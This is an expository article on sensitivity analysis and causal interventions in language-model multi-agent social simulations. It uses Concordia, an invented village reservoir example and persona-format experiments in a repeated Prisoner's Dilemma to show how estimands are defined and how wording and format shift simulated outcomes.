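# Sensitivity analysis and causal interventions in language-model multi-agent simulations

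## How a language-model simulation works and where it can be changed

A language-model multi-agent simulation is a computer model of a social situation in which a large language model writes what each participant says and does. A researcher describes the setting and characters in prose. A program then gives the language model one character's circumstances at a time, and the other characters respond to what it writes for that character. Researchers use these simulations to study subjects including cooperation, how opinions change, how social norms emerge, and the effects of content moderation and platform design (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*).

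One sample scenario in Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, simulates election day in an imaginary town in which two characters run for mayor, a third spreads disinformation about one of them, and two more simply vote. If the simulation were run again without the disinformation and a different candidate won, the disinformation would seem to have affected the result. Removing it is a causal intervention, a deliberate change to one thing that is supposed to account for the difference in outcome. The natural way to check that conclusion is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's results change when its inputs and assumptions change. The check matters more than usual here because a language model responds to the wording of a situation as well as to the situation itself.

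A run is one complete execution of a simulation, from its starting text to its final outcome. The configuration is everything the researcher fixes before a run: the model, sampling settings, prompts, personas, memory format, rules and interaction order. The treatment is the one change whose effect the researcher wants to know.

### One round in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, which takes its structure from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, players say what their characters attempt, and one participant, the game master, says what happens as a result. Concordia's game master is a language model, with or without added code, that determines the outcomes of agents' actions and generates what the agents observe. Observations,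 actions and outcomes are all English sentences.

In an invented example, five villagers share a reservoir through a dry month, and each decides every morning how much water to draw. The outcome of interest is how much water is left on day thirty. On the third morning, a farmer called Marta takes her turn.

The game master first updates its description of the village and sends Marta the part she could see: the reservoir is a little under half full, and nobody else is at the pump. The program adds this observation to her long-term memory, a store of sentences about her made-up past and the run so far. The full store would be too much for the model to process at once, so separate parts of the program, which Concordia calls components, search it for relevant entries and prompt the model to condense them. One of Concordia's sample agents has components for just three questions, which Vezhnevets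 and colleagues took from the political scientists March and Olsen: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The program joins the answers into a single prompt that ends by asking what Marta does next, and the model completes the text with "Marta fills two extra barrels before the others arrive."

At this point Marta has only attempted this. The game master's prompt combines the state of the village with what she tried to do. After some intermediate reasoning, the model writes an event statement: "Marta draws 200 litres. Tomas, coming up the road, sees the second barrel." The game master then determines who noticed. Tomas receives a sentence about the barrel, the other three villagers receive nothing, and the next villager's turn begins.

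M is the language model, z is an agent's condensed statements, and w is the game master's description of the world. The functions f are templates that turn z and w into prompts, and ~ means "drawn at random from".

- Action: a ~ M(fₐ(z))
- Event: e ~ M(fₑ(w), a)
- Observation: o ~ M(fₒ(w′)), where w′ is the description after the event

All three steps, and most of the updates to z and w between them, are randomly sampled from a prompted model. The wording of the prompt and the randomness of sampling can therefore affect every stage of a round, including the stages that simulate the physical world.

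Concordia lets the researcher keep important quantities in code, as grounded variables, instead of leaving them to prose. The standard example is money, where the game master tracks how much each agent holds and can refuse a payment larger than the balance. In the invented village, the water level would be grounded, and the code would subtract 200 litres from a stored number. The rest of the village exists as natural-language state, a description of the simulated world stored as text instead of numerical variables. This state includes whether Tomas resents the second barrel, and also the fact that he was on the road, which the researcher never specified.

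Grounding protects the stored number better than it protects the step that converts an agent's words into that number. If the game master converts a sentence about two barrels into "200 litres", it may subtract a different amount from the reservoir when the same action is phrased differently. Concordia lets the researcher avoid this by requiring an agent to answer with a number or choose from a list instead of writing freely. This makes the action easier to measure, but it also changes the question the agent faces.

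The game master can also make errors. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 short Concordia simulations in late 2024 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from that year, and reported that the game master struggled to produce coherent effects from the agents' actions. Much stronger models exist now, so this result doesn't measure current performance. It does show that the environment in these simulations, like the agents, is a source of behaviour and can introduce its own errors.

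### The contrast with a classical agent-based model

Agent-based models are decades older than language models. In a classical one the programmer writes every tendency by hand: how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to, what it remembers. A classical version of the invented village might give each villager the rule

draw = g × (water level) / 5

with g a number for greed. To find out what greed does, the researcher changes g from 0.10 to 0.15. A comparison of the two program files shows one altered number, and the change can reach the rest of the model only through that rule.

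*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback of classical models: they often reduce agents to simple reward-maximisers and their surroundings to a few variables. Villagers in such a model gossip at the pump only if someone codes gossip. In a language-model simulation they can gossip from the start, but the researcher has no parameter g to set. The researcher instead describes the villagers as rather grasping, and that phrase may also change how the model portrays their honesty and friendships.

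The collective results of a classical model can also depend heavily on starting conditions and modelling assumptions, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, but its assumptions are written down as rules and values that a critic can find and vary one by one. A simulation can combine both approaches. A component of Concordia's game master can contain a differential equation or any other hand-built model, provided that it can express its state in words, and the 2025 version of the library lets designers mix Python code and model calls as they like. The researcher decides how much of the world to ground in code or hand-built models, and that decision determines how much of the world can later be changed cleanly.

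### Outcome, configuration and chance

Ye and colleagues supply a compact notation. Let θ stand for the configuration and ξ for everything that chance settles in a particular run. An outcome is then a function of both, Y(θ, ξ). Let p be a change to one component of the configuration with the others held fixed, and θₚ the configuration after that change. The effect of p is

Δ(p) = E[ Y(θₚ, ξ) − Y(θ, ξ) ]

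where E is the average over ξ. In the invented village, let p be a notice board that lists each household's daily draw. If the month ends with 12,000 litres on average without the board and 15,000 with it, Δ(p) is 3,000 litres. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so two separate batches of runs are enough to estimate it. Nobody has to watch the same luck play out twice.

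ξ includes the model's sampling of words and, in the original Concordia, the random order of agents within each step. It also includes the timing of server replies, because Concordia updates components concurrently to save time and does not guarantee their order. When one component draws on another, a slow reply can change what the next prompt contains. Personas, such as those of five villagers, belong to θ if they are written before the first run and reused throughout, but to ξ if they are drawn afresh for each run. In the second case, Δ(p) averages over possible casts, which is a different quantity from the effect for one fixed cast and often a more interesting one.

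θ never drops out of the formula. The 3,000 litres are the effect of the board for one model, one set of rules and one set of sentences about Marta. Reword the sentences and the study is estimating the effect at another configuration, where it may or may not be the same size.

### Representation changes and design changes

The symbol p covers two kinds of change. A design change alters the simulated situation itself, for example by adding a notice board. A representation change alters how the same situation is presented to the model, for example by using a different bullet style.

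Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of change in one simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for fifteen rounds. In one comparison, a representation change, each agent's profile appeared either as a bulleted list or as a short paragraph. In another, a design change, an agent could see up to ten recent posts from its neighbours instead of up to five. A rough test for a design change is whether a person living in the simulated world could in principle notice it, as they could with a longer feed but not with the format of their own profile.

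The same Δ(p) has a different meaning for a design change than for an implementation change. A response to feed length might be a finding about feeds, whereas a response to bullet points is a fact about the implementation. Implementation effects can be large. In a separate cooperation game, reformatting a persona changed one model's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points. Whether a design change is relevant depends on the claim being tested, and Ye and colleagues judged feed length irrelevant to the claim they were auditing.

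In practice, the border is less clear than the definitions suggest. The bulleted profile gave an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 with a key, while the paragraph stated it in words. Most people would judge the two equivalent in meaning, but a model may not treat them the same way. Turn order appears in both of the lists that Ye and colleagues provide. At the invented reservoir it is clearly part of the design, because whoever reaches the pump first finds more water. In a game of simultaneous secret choices, however, the order in which a program queries two players is only a detail of the software. Ye and colleagues also class the choice of language model as design, although changing the model doesn't alter any described fact about the simulated world. It is better for a study to report a change of model as a separate category.

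### Where a change can enter

Where a change is made in a simulation determines which model calls it affects. The examples in the last column are all from the invented village.

| Entry point | Where the change goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or standing instructions | Every call that shares them | "Answer briefly" becomes "Explain your reasons" |
| Persona | Calls for one agent | Marta becomes a newcomer to the village |
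| Memory | Calls for one agent, when the program retrieves the entry | Marta remembers an earlier drought |
| Shared scenario text | All agents, and often the game master | The village has a notice board of daily draws |
| Game-master instructions | The game master alone | Neighbours usually notice who is at the pump |
| Message in mid-run | Its recipients, from that round on | On day ten the district announces a fine |
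| Code | The rules, the grounded variables and the handling of replies | The pump shuts off at 100 litres per household |

The same content can go in at more than one of these points, and its effect depends on where it goes. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) describes Concordia simulations of governments in which agents play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, some of them under a governance charter. The researchers put the charter in the agents' memories and kept it out of the game master's prompt. They also kept the game master strictly reactive, so it introduced no corruption-related events of its own. If the game master had also received the charter, corruption might have fallen because the agents behaved better or only because the charter changed how the game master narrated events.

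Lombardi and Lenci used agent memory for a similar reason. Their test sentences included a request to open a window whose handle was broken. The handle was broken in every version, and they varied only which of the two characters knew about it.

A change at one entry point can also change others. Concordia can generate an agent's past in stages, using a few traits and facts to produce a backstory, then using the backstory to produce a set of formative memories. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used randomised personality scores in this way to simulate participants in classic psychology experiments, then discarded the scores once the memories existed. If a researcher edits one score in such a system and regenerates the agent, the model writes a new biography, so the new agent differs from the old one in more than the edited trait.

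The same scenario text can create different conditions for different agents. Matyas and colleagues at first placed all their participants in a common location, such as a local café, just before the laboratory appointment. A public, sociable setting clashed with some characters' personality or needs, and this set off psychological conflict in the agents, which were designed to detect such conflict. The researchers then replaced the shared location with one generated to suit each character.

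Changing a message partway through a run leaves everything before it unchanged. In one of the same team's experiments, a participant finishes a tedious task of turning pegs, and an experimenter then offers $5 for telling the next person that it was enjoyable. A researcher could change the sum without changing the participant's biography or the description of the task. Concordia's second version makes it easier to keep the earlier part fixed because it added support for saving a simulation's state, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*.

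Of the places where a simulation can be changed, the code is the one readers of a study are least likely to see. In the cooperation game that Ye and colleagues ran, the program recorded "Defect" whenever it could not parse a model's reply after one retry, so a format that produced more garbled replies would also have made agents appear to defect more often. The scheduler also matters, because Concordia can run agents simultaneously, in turns or asynchronously. By the United Nations University's count, even a standard example with two to four agents takes 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python, which can contain many choices that don't appear in any prompt. According to the university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), it published the exact copy of Concordia 2.4.0 behind its results when it released its own tool for building such simulations. That copy includes two small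 patches to the game master, which are part of θ just as personas are.

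## Stating the counterfactual claim before running anything

The claim "Posting everyone's withdrawals makes the villagers keep to their quotas" is too vague to test in a simulation. It doesn't specify who the villagers are, what the notice contains, who reads it or what happens in the village without it. Two researchers could each run a sound comparison, get opposite answers and both be right, because they measured different quantities.

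A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including what it averages over. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) gives the example of the effect of quitting social media for one week among all heavy users in the United States. A trial produces an estimate of that quantity, which differs from the true value because of sampling variability. According to the article, specifying the estimand matters as much in experiments as in observational research. Random assignment makes the comparison between two conditions fair, but it doesn't determine what the comparison measures.

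In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) list the parts of an estimand in medicine: a population, the actions compared, an outcome and a causal contrast, such as the difference or ratio between outcomes under the two actions. They recommend writing out the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, even for a study that only observes patients. A short label such as "semaglutide therapy", or "posting" in a simulation, doesn't fully specify an action. "Semaglutide therapy", for example, doesn't settle whether a patient who stops because of serious side effects is still following the treatment.

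### The reservoir example

In a smaller version of the invented village, four villagers, Marta, Tomas, Ines and Pavel, draw on one reservoir for ten rounds. Each makes one withdrawal per round, with a quota of 100 litres, and they can talk between rounds. They give the amount as a number, which the program subtracts from the stored water level. The treatment is a public notice that lists each withdrawal with the villager's name. In the control condition, only the villager who drew the water knows the amount. The outcome Y is the share of withdrawals at or below the quota. A run has 4 × 10 = 40 withdrawals, so if 26 are within quota, Y is 0.65.

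"Public" still needs a definition. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) distinguishes between information that exists and information that agents are aware of. The notice could hang at the pump, with the game master deciding who stops to read it, in which case the experiment measures the effect of having a notice. The program could instead copy the list into every villager's next observation, which would measure the effect of everyone having read it.

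Medical researchers similarly distinguish the effect of assigning people to a treatment from the effect if everyone had followed their assigned treatment. Hernán and colleagues warn that a researcher can't get the latter simply by comparing the people who complied. Villagers who bother to read a notice, for example, may be careful with water anyway. The invented study copies the list into every observation.

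Li and Tao also break a simulator into named parts, including its starting conditions, a visibility rule for who sees what, a scheduler for who acts when, and a transition rule for how the world changes. The notice alters the visibility rule. If the scheduler also differs between the two experimental conditions, researchers can't attribute the result to either change.

The prompt can introduce another ambiguity. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, point out that a price stated in a prompt can be read as one that someone set or as one that happened to be at that level. A customer's expected behavior differs between the two readings because real prices vary along with other things. Similarly, a village that posts withdrawals might have a history of water theft. The written reservoir claim should therefore specify that an experimenter assigns the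 notice by coin toss, regardless of the village's history.

### Models, mechanisms and people

Suppose the share within quota rises when withdrawals are public. This could be a finding about how certain language models behave in this setting, how publicity works in a group that shares a resource, or what real villagers would do.

A claim about the models needs evidence only from the simulation. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this behavioural characterisation, a description of what a model does under specified prompts and tasks. This kind of claim requires repeated runs and conditions that differ only in the treatment. Lin lists a difference in prompt length as a confound, which applies here because the notice adds text. A claim about language models in general also requires testing more than one model.

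A claim about the mechanism has to explain why the share rises. One explanation might be that villagers hold back because their neighbours can identify and confront whoever draws too much. Repeating the basic comparison can't establish this, because the share might also rise if agents took the notice as a hint that the quota mattered. The researcher needs runs that disable the proposed mechanism, for example by removing the names from the notice. Even then, Li and Tao argue that simulation results are conditional implications of the assumed mechanisms and implementation choices.

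A claim about people needs human data. Lin requires a simulation of humans to reproduce human response distributions or experimental effects, and to keep matching them when the prompt format, task design or human comparison population changes.

A model can match humans on individual behaviour and still get the effect of an intervention wrong, as Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bias Cascade* with a constructed game. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first player always repeats the earlier choice. If the second player can't see that choice, he repeats his own, and the two match half the time. If he can see it, a human copies it and they always match, whereas the model in this construction picks the opposite and they never do. Showing the choice therefore raises the matching rate by 1/2 among humans and lowers it by 1/2 among models. Yet every player,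 human or model, chooses 1 half the time in every round and condition, so a check of individual choices would find no difference between humans and models.

Comparing the effects themselves is better, but the test can be too easy to pass. A common test checks whether the simulated effect is within a preset margin of the human effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) shows that a reference that ignores the treatment and always predicts zero effect passes whenever the 90 per cent interval around the human estimate lies entirely within that margin of zero. Suppose publicity raised compliance among real villagers by 0.04, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07. With a margin of 0.10, a simulation in which publicity had no effect would pass.

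### How much evidence a claim needs

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) ranks claims by how strong the robustness evidence for each must be.

- An exploratory probe generates a hypothesis or illustrates a possible dynamic. It needs modest evidence, but enough to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.
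- A mechanism claim explains why a collective outcome emerges. It needs stronger checks across agent descriptions, memory, interaction rules, the environment and measurement.
- A policy or intervention claim evaluates something that somebody might do, such as introducing a moderation rule. It needs the strongest checks, because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

This ladder concerns robustness, and even a very robust result about models doesn't establish a claim about people. The result could hold across a hundred rewordings because current models share the same tendency. Ye and colleagues add that generalising to human behaviour also requires external validation. The evidence a policy claim needs depends on whom the policy governs. Tests on AI agents are the relevant evidence for a rule governing a market in which those agents trade, but a rule for a real irrigation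 district needs evidence about people.

Ye and colleagues consider the objection that these simulations should only generate hypotheses, since the agents aren't human. They reply that researchers already use the simulations to test policies, and that claims which survive audits across models deserve more weight than claims which don't, even if both remain weaker than evidence from human subjects. This is a reasonable way to rank simulated results, but a decision-maker with no human data still wouldn't know how much weight to give the best of them.

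### What the effect is averaged over

The average effect over runs, Δ(p), belongs to one configuration. For the notice, call it τ(v, m, c), where v is the wording, m the model and c the cast of personas. A broader estimand averages these effects over a stated population:

τ̄ = E[ τ(v, m, c) ], with v, m and c drawn from stated distributions

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define a similar quantity for chatbot experiments. They take the effect of a message among similar conversational contexts, then average it across contexts.

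Suppose five wordings of the invented village give effects of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05, with an average of 0.08. A researcher who used only the first wording would report 0.20, and a thousand more runs would make that figure more precise without revealing that another reasonable wording reverses the effect. The average alone doesn't show this reversal either, so a study should also report the spread of effects.

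Wording can change the direction of simulated effects. Zheng and colleagues simulated 30 experiments based on classic human studies. In a test with GLM-5.3, they reworded only the instruction that sets up the agents' roles. With the original instruction, an average of 6.2 of the 30 effects ran opposite to the human finding. Across five paraphrases, that average ranged from 4.4 to 9.6.

Models also differ in their sensitivity. In the cooperation game run by Ye and colleagues, the change of persona format that had a large effect on GPT-5.2 shifted DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate by only about 1 percentage point. Both results are changes in the level of cooperation, which can change without altering the effect of a treatment. If a new format raised compliance equally in the public and private villages, the difference between them would stay the same, but a researcher can't assume that the format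 will affect both equally.

The stated population should be one the study can sample. If a researcher writes five paraphrases by hand, the results support a claim about only those five. A claim about a wider set needs a rule for generating wordings and a sample of the wordings it produces. Defining a population of models is harder because there is no obvious one to sample from, so it is clearer to name three models, give them equal weight and also report each one separately. For personas, the researcher can fix one cast or draw a new cast from a written list for each run.

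The run is the unit of analysis, however broad the average. The four villagers influence one another, so the 40 withdrawals in a run are not 40 independent tests of the notice. The average also does not show the run-level counterfactual, which is what a particular run would have produced under the other condition.

### What to hold fixed and what to leave free

"Holding everything else constant" is good advice only for things that come before the treatment. Zheng and colleagues build their benchmark, REFLEX, on a distinction between fixed initial factors, the manipulation itself and the later changes it causes. In the reservoir study the distinction looks like this:

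| Role | In the invented village | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting factors | Model, sampling settings, personas, quota, initial water level, rules for talking | Keeps them the same in both conditions, or draws them from the same distribution |
| Treatment | The list of names and amounts in every villager's observation | Includes it in one condition only |
| Consequences | What villagers say and remember, grudges, later water levels | Leaves them free and records them |

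Suppose the notice raises the share within quota from 0.60 to 0.75. Much of the rise comes from talk: Tomas reads that Marta drew 180 litres, complains to her, and she draws less in the next round. A researcher who wants a cleaner comparison gives both villages the same scripted conversation. Tomas can no longer complain, and the share with the notice is only 0.63. The apparent effect falls from 0.15 to 0.03 because the script prevents the complaints that the notice would have prompted.

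The 0.15 is the total effect, which includes the effects of everything the treatment changes. The 0.03 is a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the notice when the conversation is held at a particular content. Both are legitimate estimands, but it is a mistake to report 0.03 as the answer to whether publicity works.

The same error can enter during analysis. A researcher might compare only runs without complaints, to remove the influence of talk. But a public village with no complaints is probably one whose villagers were frugal from the start, while a private village with no complaints may include villagers who drew heavily without being caught. The comparison then attributes this existing difference to the notice. The risk grows when a language model scores transcripts for qualities such as trust, because the score looks like a background trait even if the treatment changed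 it. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proposes assigning each AI-generated variable a causal role, such as treatment, state before the action, or later event that the estimand must address.

Scripting is a crude way to isolate a direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes estimands that set the intermediate variable, here the conversation, to a random draw from what occurs under one treatment. Both villages could receive conversations borrowed from private runs, and any remaining difference would be a direct effect. The researcher could measure the effect that passes through conversation by keeping the notice in place and comparing outcomes under conversations borrowed from public runs with outcomes under those from private runs. In a text simulation, though, borrowed conversations may contradict what has happened in the run. Pavel might thank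 Ines for water she never gave him, and the agents would respond to the contradiction. The total effect is therefore the better default, unless the claim is about a particular causal path.

Sometimes a researcher is more interested in the effect of something the treatment causes than in the effect of the treatment itself. Fresh and Shin imagine people randomly assigned to an uncivil chatbot. A therapist calms the exchange and an internet troll escalates it, so the incivility each one experiences depends partly on who they are. Randomisation identifies the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility. Similarly, an experiment on public notices in the village doesn't by itself measure the effect of public shaming, because the shaming depends on who the villagers are and how much they drew.

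The estimand also has to cover events that make the outcome impossible. If the reservoir runs dry in round seven, nobody can withdraw anything in rounds eight to ten. Hernán and colleagues call these competing events and insist that they belong in the causal question. The invented study always divides by 40 and counts each missing withdrawal as outside quota, so preventing a dry reservoir is part of the notice's total effect. Refilling the reservoir every round would instead measure the effect of publicity when water can't run out.

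### A weak and a strong version of the claim

The weak version of the invented claim covers one configuration:

> Showing everyone a list of names and withdrawals, instead of keeping withdrawals private, raises the average share of withdrawals within quota over ten rounds. This claim applies to one named model, one set of prompts and one fixed cast of four villagers.

The predicted direction is upward, so τ(v, m, c) > 0. This is a claim about a model. Even an exploratory probe of it would need a check with another wording and another model to meet the standard of Ye and colleagues. The prediction could easily fail, since frugal villagers would also learn from the notice how much their neighbours are taking, and might then take more.

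The strong version states a population, a minimum size and a mechanism:

> The same notice raises the share within quota by at least 0.05, averaged equally over three named models, wordings generated by a stated rule, and casts drawn from a stated list of personas. It raises the share in each model. The average rise is at most half as large when the notice lists amounts without names.

The minimum of 0.05 amounts to two more withdrawals within quota out of 40. The prediction is again an increase, larger for the named notice than for the anonymous one. If both notices work equally well, the claim about the size of the effect can still hold, but the claim that the effect depends on identifying people fails. Writing this down before the first run, and preferably preregistering it, prevents the researcher from choosing the mechanism after seeing the results.

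Even the strong version of the claim is only about simulated villagers. A claim about real villagers would have to specify a human population and would need data from human groups that faced a comparable quota with and without the notice.

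## Measuring how much wording and format move the outcome

Averaging an effect over several wordings multiplies the number of runs a study needs. Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on how much the outcome changes when only the presentation of the situation changes. Researchers have reported anything from no detectable change to shifts of more than 75 percentage points. They have also used different standards for deciding whether two versions have the same meaning, which makes their figures harder to compare.

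### Early evidence on formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt formatting alone. Each prompt contained one or more solved examples followed by a new case, with fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers varied the capitalization, punctuation, spacing and numbering style without changing the words. For each task, they computed the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy across the formats they tried.

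With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early ChatGPT, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using larger models or more solved examples did not eliminate the spread.

These models are all old now, and the effect sizes may not carry over to current ones. Sclar and colleagues' result about comparisons between models is more useful here. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, switching to another format made the other model win by at least two points about 14% of the time. In roughly three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

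Unlike accuracy tests, most social simulations have no correct answers to compare against. In 2024, researchers studying simulated social dynamics therefore chose a reference model with known behaviour and prompted language models to imitate it. Some prompts came close, but minor rewordings and even changes in whitespace affected how closely the language models matched the reference. Without it, the researchers could not have told which version of a prompt was less accurate.

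### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on interacting agents. Their cooperation game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other does, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

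Each run lasted ten rounds, and agents saw the history of earlier rounds before each choice. The researchers ran every condition 30 times with each of four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The main outcome was the share of choices that were "Cooperate". In the persona experiment, both agents had the same persona, which the researchers wrote as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table with labelled rows. The three versions appear below, matched piece by piece.

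| Part of the persona | Prose | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You are a strategic participant" | "Persona profile:" | Column headings "Persona" and "Value" |
| Payoff | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Same words as the list, labelled "Goal" |
| Opponent | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Same words as the list, labelled "Observation focus" |
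| Adjustment | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Same words as the list, labelled "Strategy" |
| Manner | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Same words as the list, labelled "Style" |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their choices with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted one, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62.0 to 88.3). Their average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. Ye and colleagues' earlier paper on robustness audits reported a gap of 76 percentage points, but it drew on the same simulation settings, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

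The next table gives the difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between each pair of formats. "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 (n.s.) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
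| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (n.s.) | −6.3 (n.s.) |

The largest shift for each model therefore ranged from 7.7 points for DeepSeek to 77.7 for Claude Haiku.

The three texts differ in wording as well as layout, though most readers would probably say they describe the same player. The prose gives the model an identity with "You are", which the list and the table drop. "Strategic" describes the participant in the prose but is part of an instruction in the other two. Staying competitive is a condition attached to another clause in the prose, whereas in the list and the table it is a separate item with the same standing as the payoff. Sclar and colleagues allowed no change of wording, so they would not have counted the prose as equivalent to either of the others.

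The list and the table make a cleaner comparison because they give the same four instructions word for word, and the table adds only headings and labels. Switching between them changed cooperation by 74.0 points in GPT-5.2 and 63.3 in Claude Haiku, so the wording of the instructions can't explain these two models' low cooperation under the list. Gemini cooperated about equally under the list and the table, but about 36 points more under the prose, which could be a response to the changed words or to the prose format. A fourth persona, with the list's exact sentences run together as a paragraph, would distinguish between these two explanations.

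It isn't clear why a list should make agents defect. One guess is that the persona's instructions conflict. Maximising long-term payoff is a reason to keep a cooperative partner, while looking for exploitable patterns suggests taking advantage of one. The table ranks the payoff higher by labelling it the "Goal" and the search for patterns an "Observation focus". The prose also puts the payoff first, as the participant's focus. The list gives the two instructions equal standing. This explanation would fit the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, but not Gemini, which cooperated no more with the labels than without them.

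If the guess is right, formatting affects ambiguous personas more than clear ones. A researcher could test this by deleting the sentence about exploitable patterns from all three versions and checking whether the gap shrinks.

### Game framing and memory format

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and the payoffs the same but changed the description of the game. The standard version named the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moralised version asked agents to choose between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A third version described the choices in terms of risk.

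Moralised wording raised cooperation by 19.3 points in GPT-5.2 and 2.2 points in DeepSeek, but had no significant effect in Claude Haiku or Gemini. Compared with the standard version, the risk version lowered cooperation by 6.7 points in DeepSeek and raised it by 3.3 points in Claude Haiku.

These rewordings change the meaning. "Exploit" carries a moral judgement that "Defect" mostly lacks, and people might well respond to it too. Ye and colleagues therefore treat framing as a condition that should qualify a claim about cooperation, but treat persona format as irrelevant to the claim. The risk version has a more basic problem. It calls cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier", but under the stated payoffs a cooperator gets 3 or 0 and a defector gets 5 or 1, so cooperation has the lower minimum payoff. An agent that behaves differently under this version may be responding to a false statement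 about the game.

The published figures also imply a difference in cooperation that neither experiment was designed to measure. Both experiments used the prose persona with GPT-5.2. In the persona experiment, cooperation was 98.2%. In the framing experiment, cooperation was 19.3 points higher with the moralised version than with the standard one. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the standard version's rate was at most 80.7%. Cooperation therefore differed by at least 17.5 points with the same model, persona and payoffs. The most likely cause is the text around the persona. For example, the basic two-agent prompt says that the other agent is a model-driven player with the same prompt framing, and the standard game description doesn't include that sentence.

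The memory experiment showed agents the earlier rounds as either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. Without the statistics, switching from a table to sentences lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points. The versions with statistics are a less pure test of format because they include results the agent would otherwise have to calculate.

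Changing the memory format from a plain table to sentences with statistics produced Gemini's largest memory-format shift, 13.8 points. This was more than twice GPT-5.2's largest, but only GPT-5.2's was statistically significant. Significance depends on how much runs vary as well as on the size of the shift, so the lack of a significant result for Gemini is no reason to think that memory format doesn't affect its agents.

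### How interaction changes sensitivity

A format can affect one agent's choice, which then becomes part of the other agent's history. To test whether this feedback enlarges the format's initial effect, Ye and colleagues compared two agents playing each other with one agent playing a fixed program.

There were four such programs. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous choice. Random picks either action with equal probability. Of the other two, one always cooperates and the other always defects. None of the programs has a persona, so the format can affect the outcome only through the one agent that does.

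The measure takes three steps:

1. For each program, subtract the agent's cooperation rate under one format from its rate under the other. Drop the sign and average the four results. This is the sensitivity against fixed opponents, S_fixed.
2. Do the same subtraction for two model agents playing each other, and again drop the sign. This is S_LLM.
3. Subtract the first from the second: A = S_LLM − S_fixed.

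A positive A is amplification, meaning that the format matters more when two agents interact. A negative A is attenuation. For GPT-5.2, the change from prose to list gave

A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481

with a 95% interval from 0.327 to 0.622. Claude Haiku's A was 0.462 and Gemini's was 0.287. For DeepSeek it was 0.013 − 0.101 = −0.088, so interaction nearly removed a difference that had been modest to begin with.

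Dropping the sign before averaging keeps opposite effects from cancelling. If a format raised cooperation by 20 points against one opponent and lowered it by 20 against another, the ordinary average would be zero even though the format mattered both times. But dropping the sign also keeps chance differences from cancelling, so even a format with no effect gives a small positive S_fixed, and small values of A should be read cautiously.

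Retaliation is a plausible cause of amplification. If a list makes an agent slightly more likely to defect early on, its partner may defect in reply, and both may then stop cooperating. Interaction can also reduce a difference. GPT-5.2's cooperation against fixed opponents differed by 0.589 on average between the prose and tabular personas, but by only 0.012 when two agents played each other, because both formats then led to almost complete cooperation. In the same model, interaction therefore strongly amplified the effect of one format change and even more strongly reduced the effect of another.

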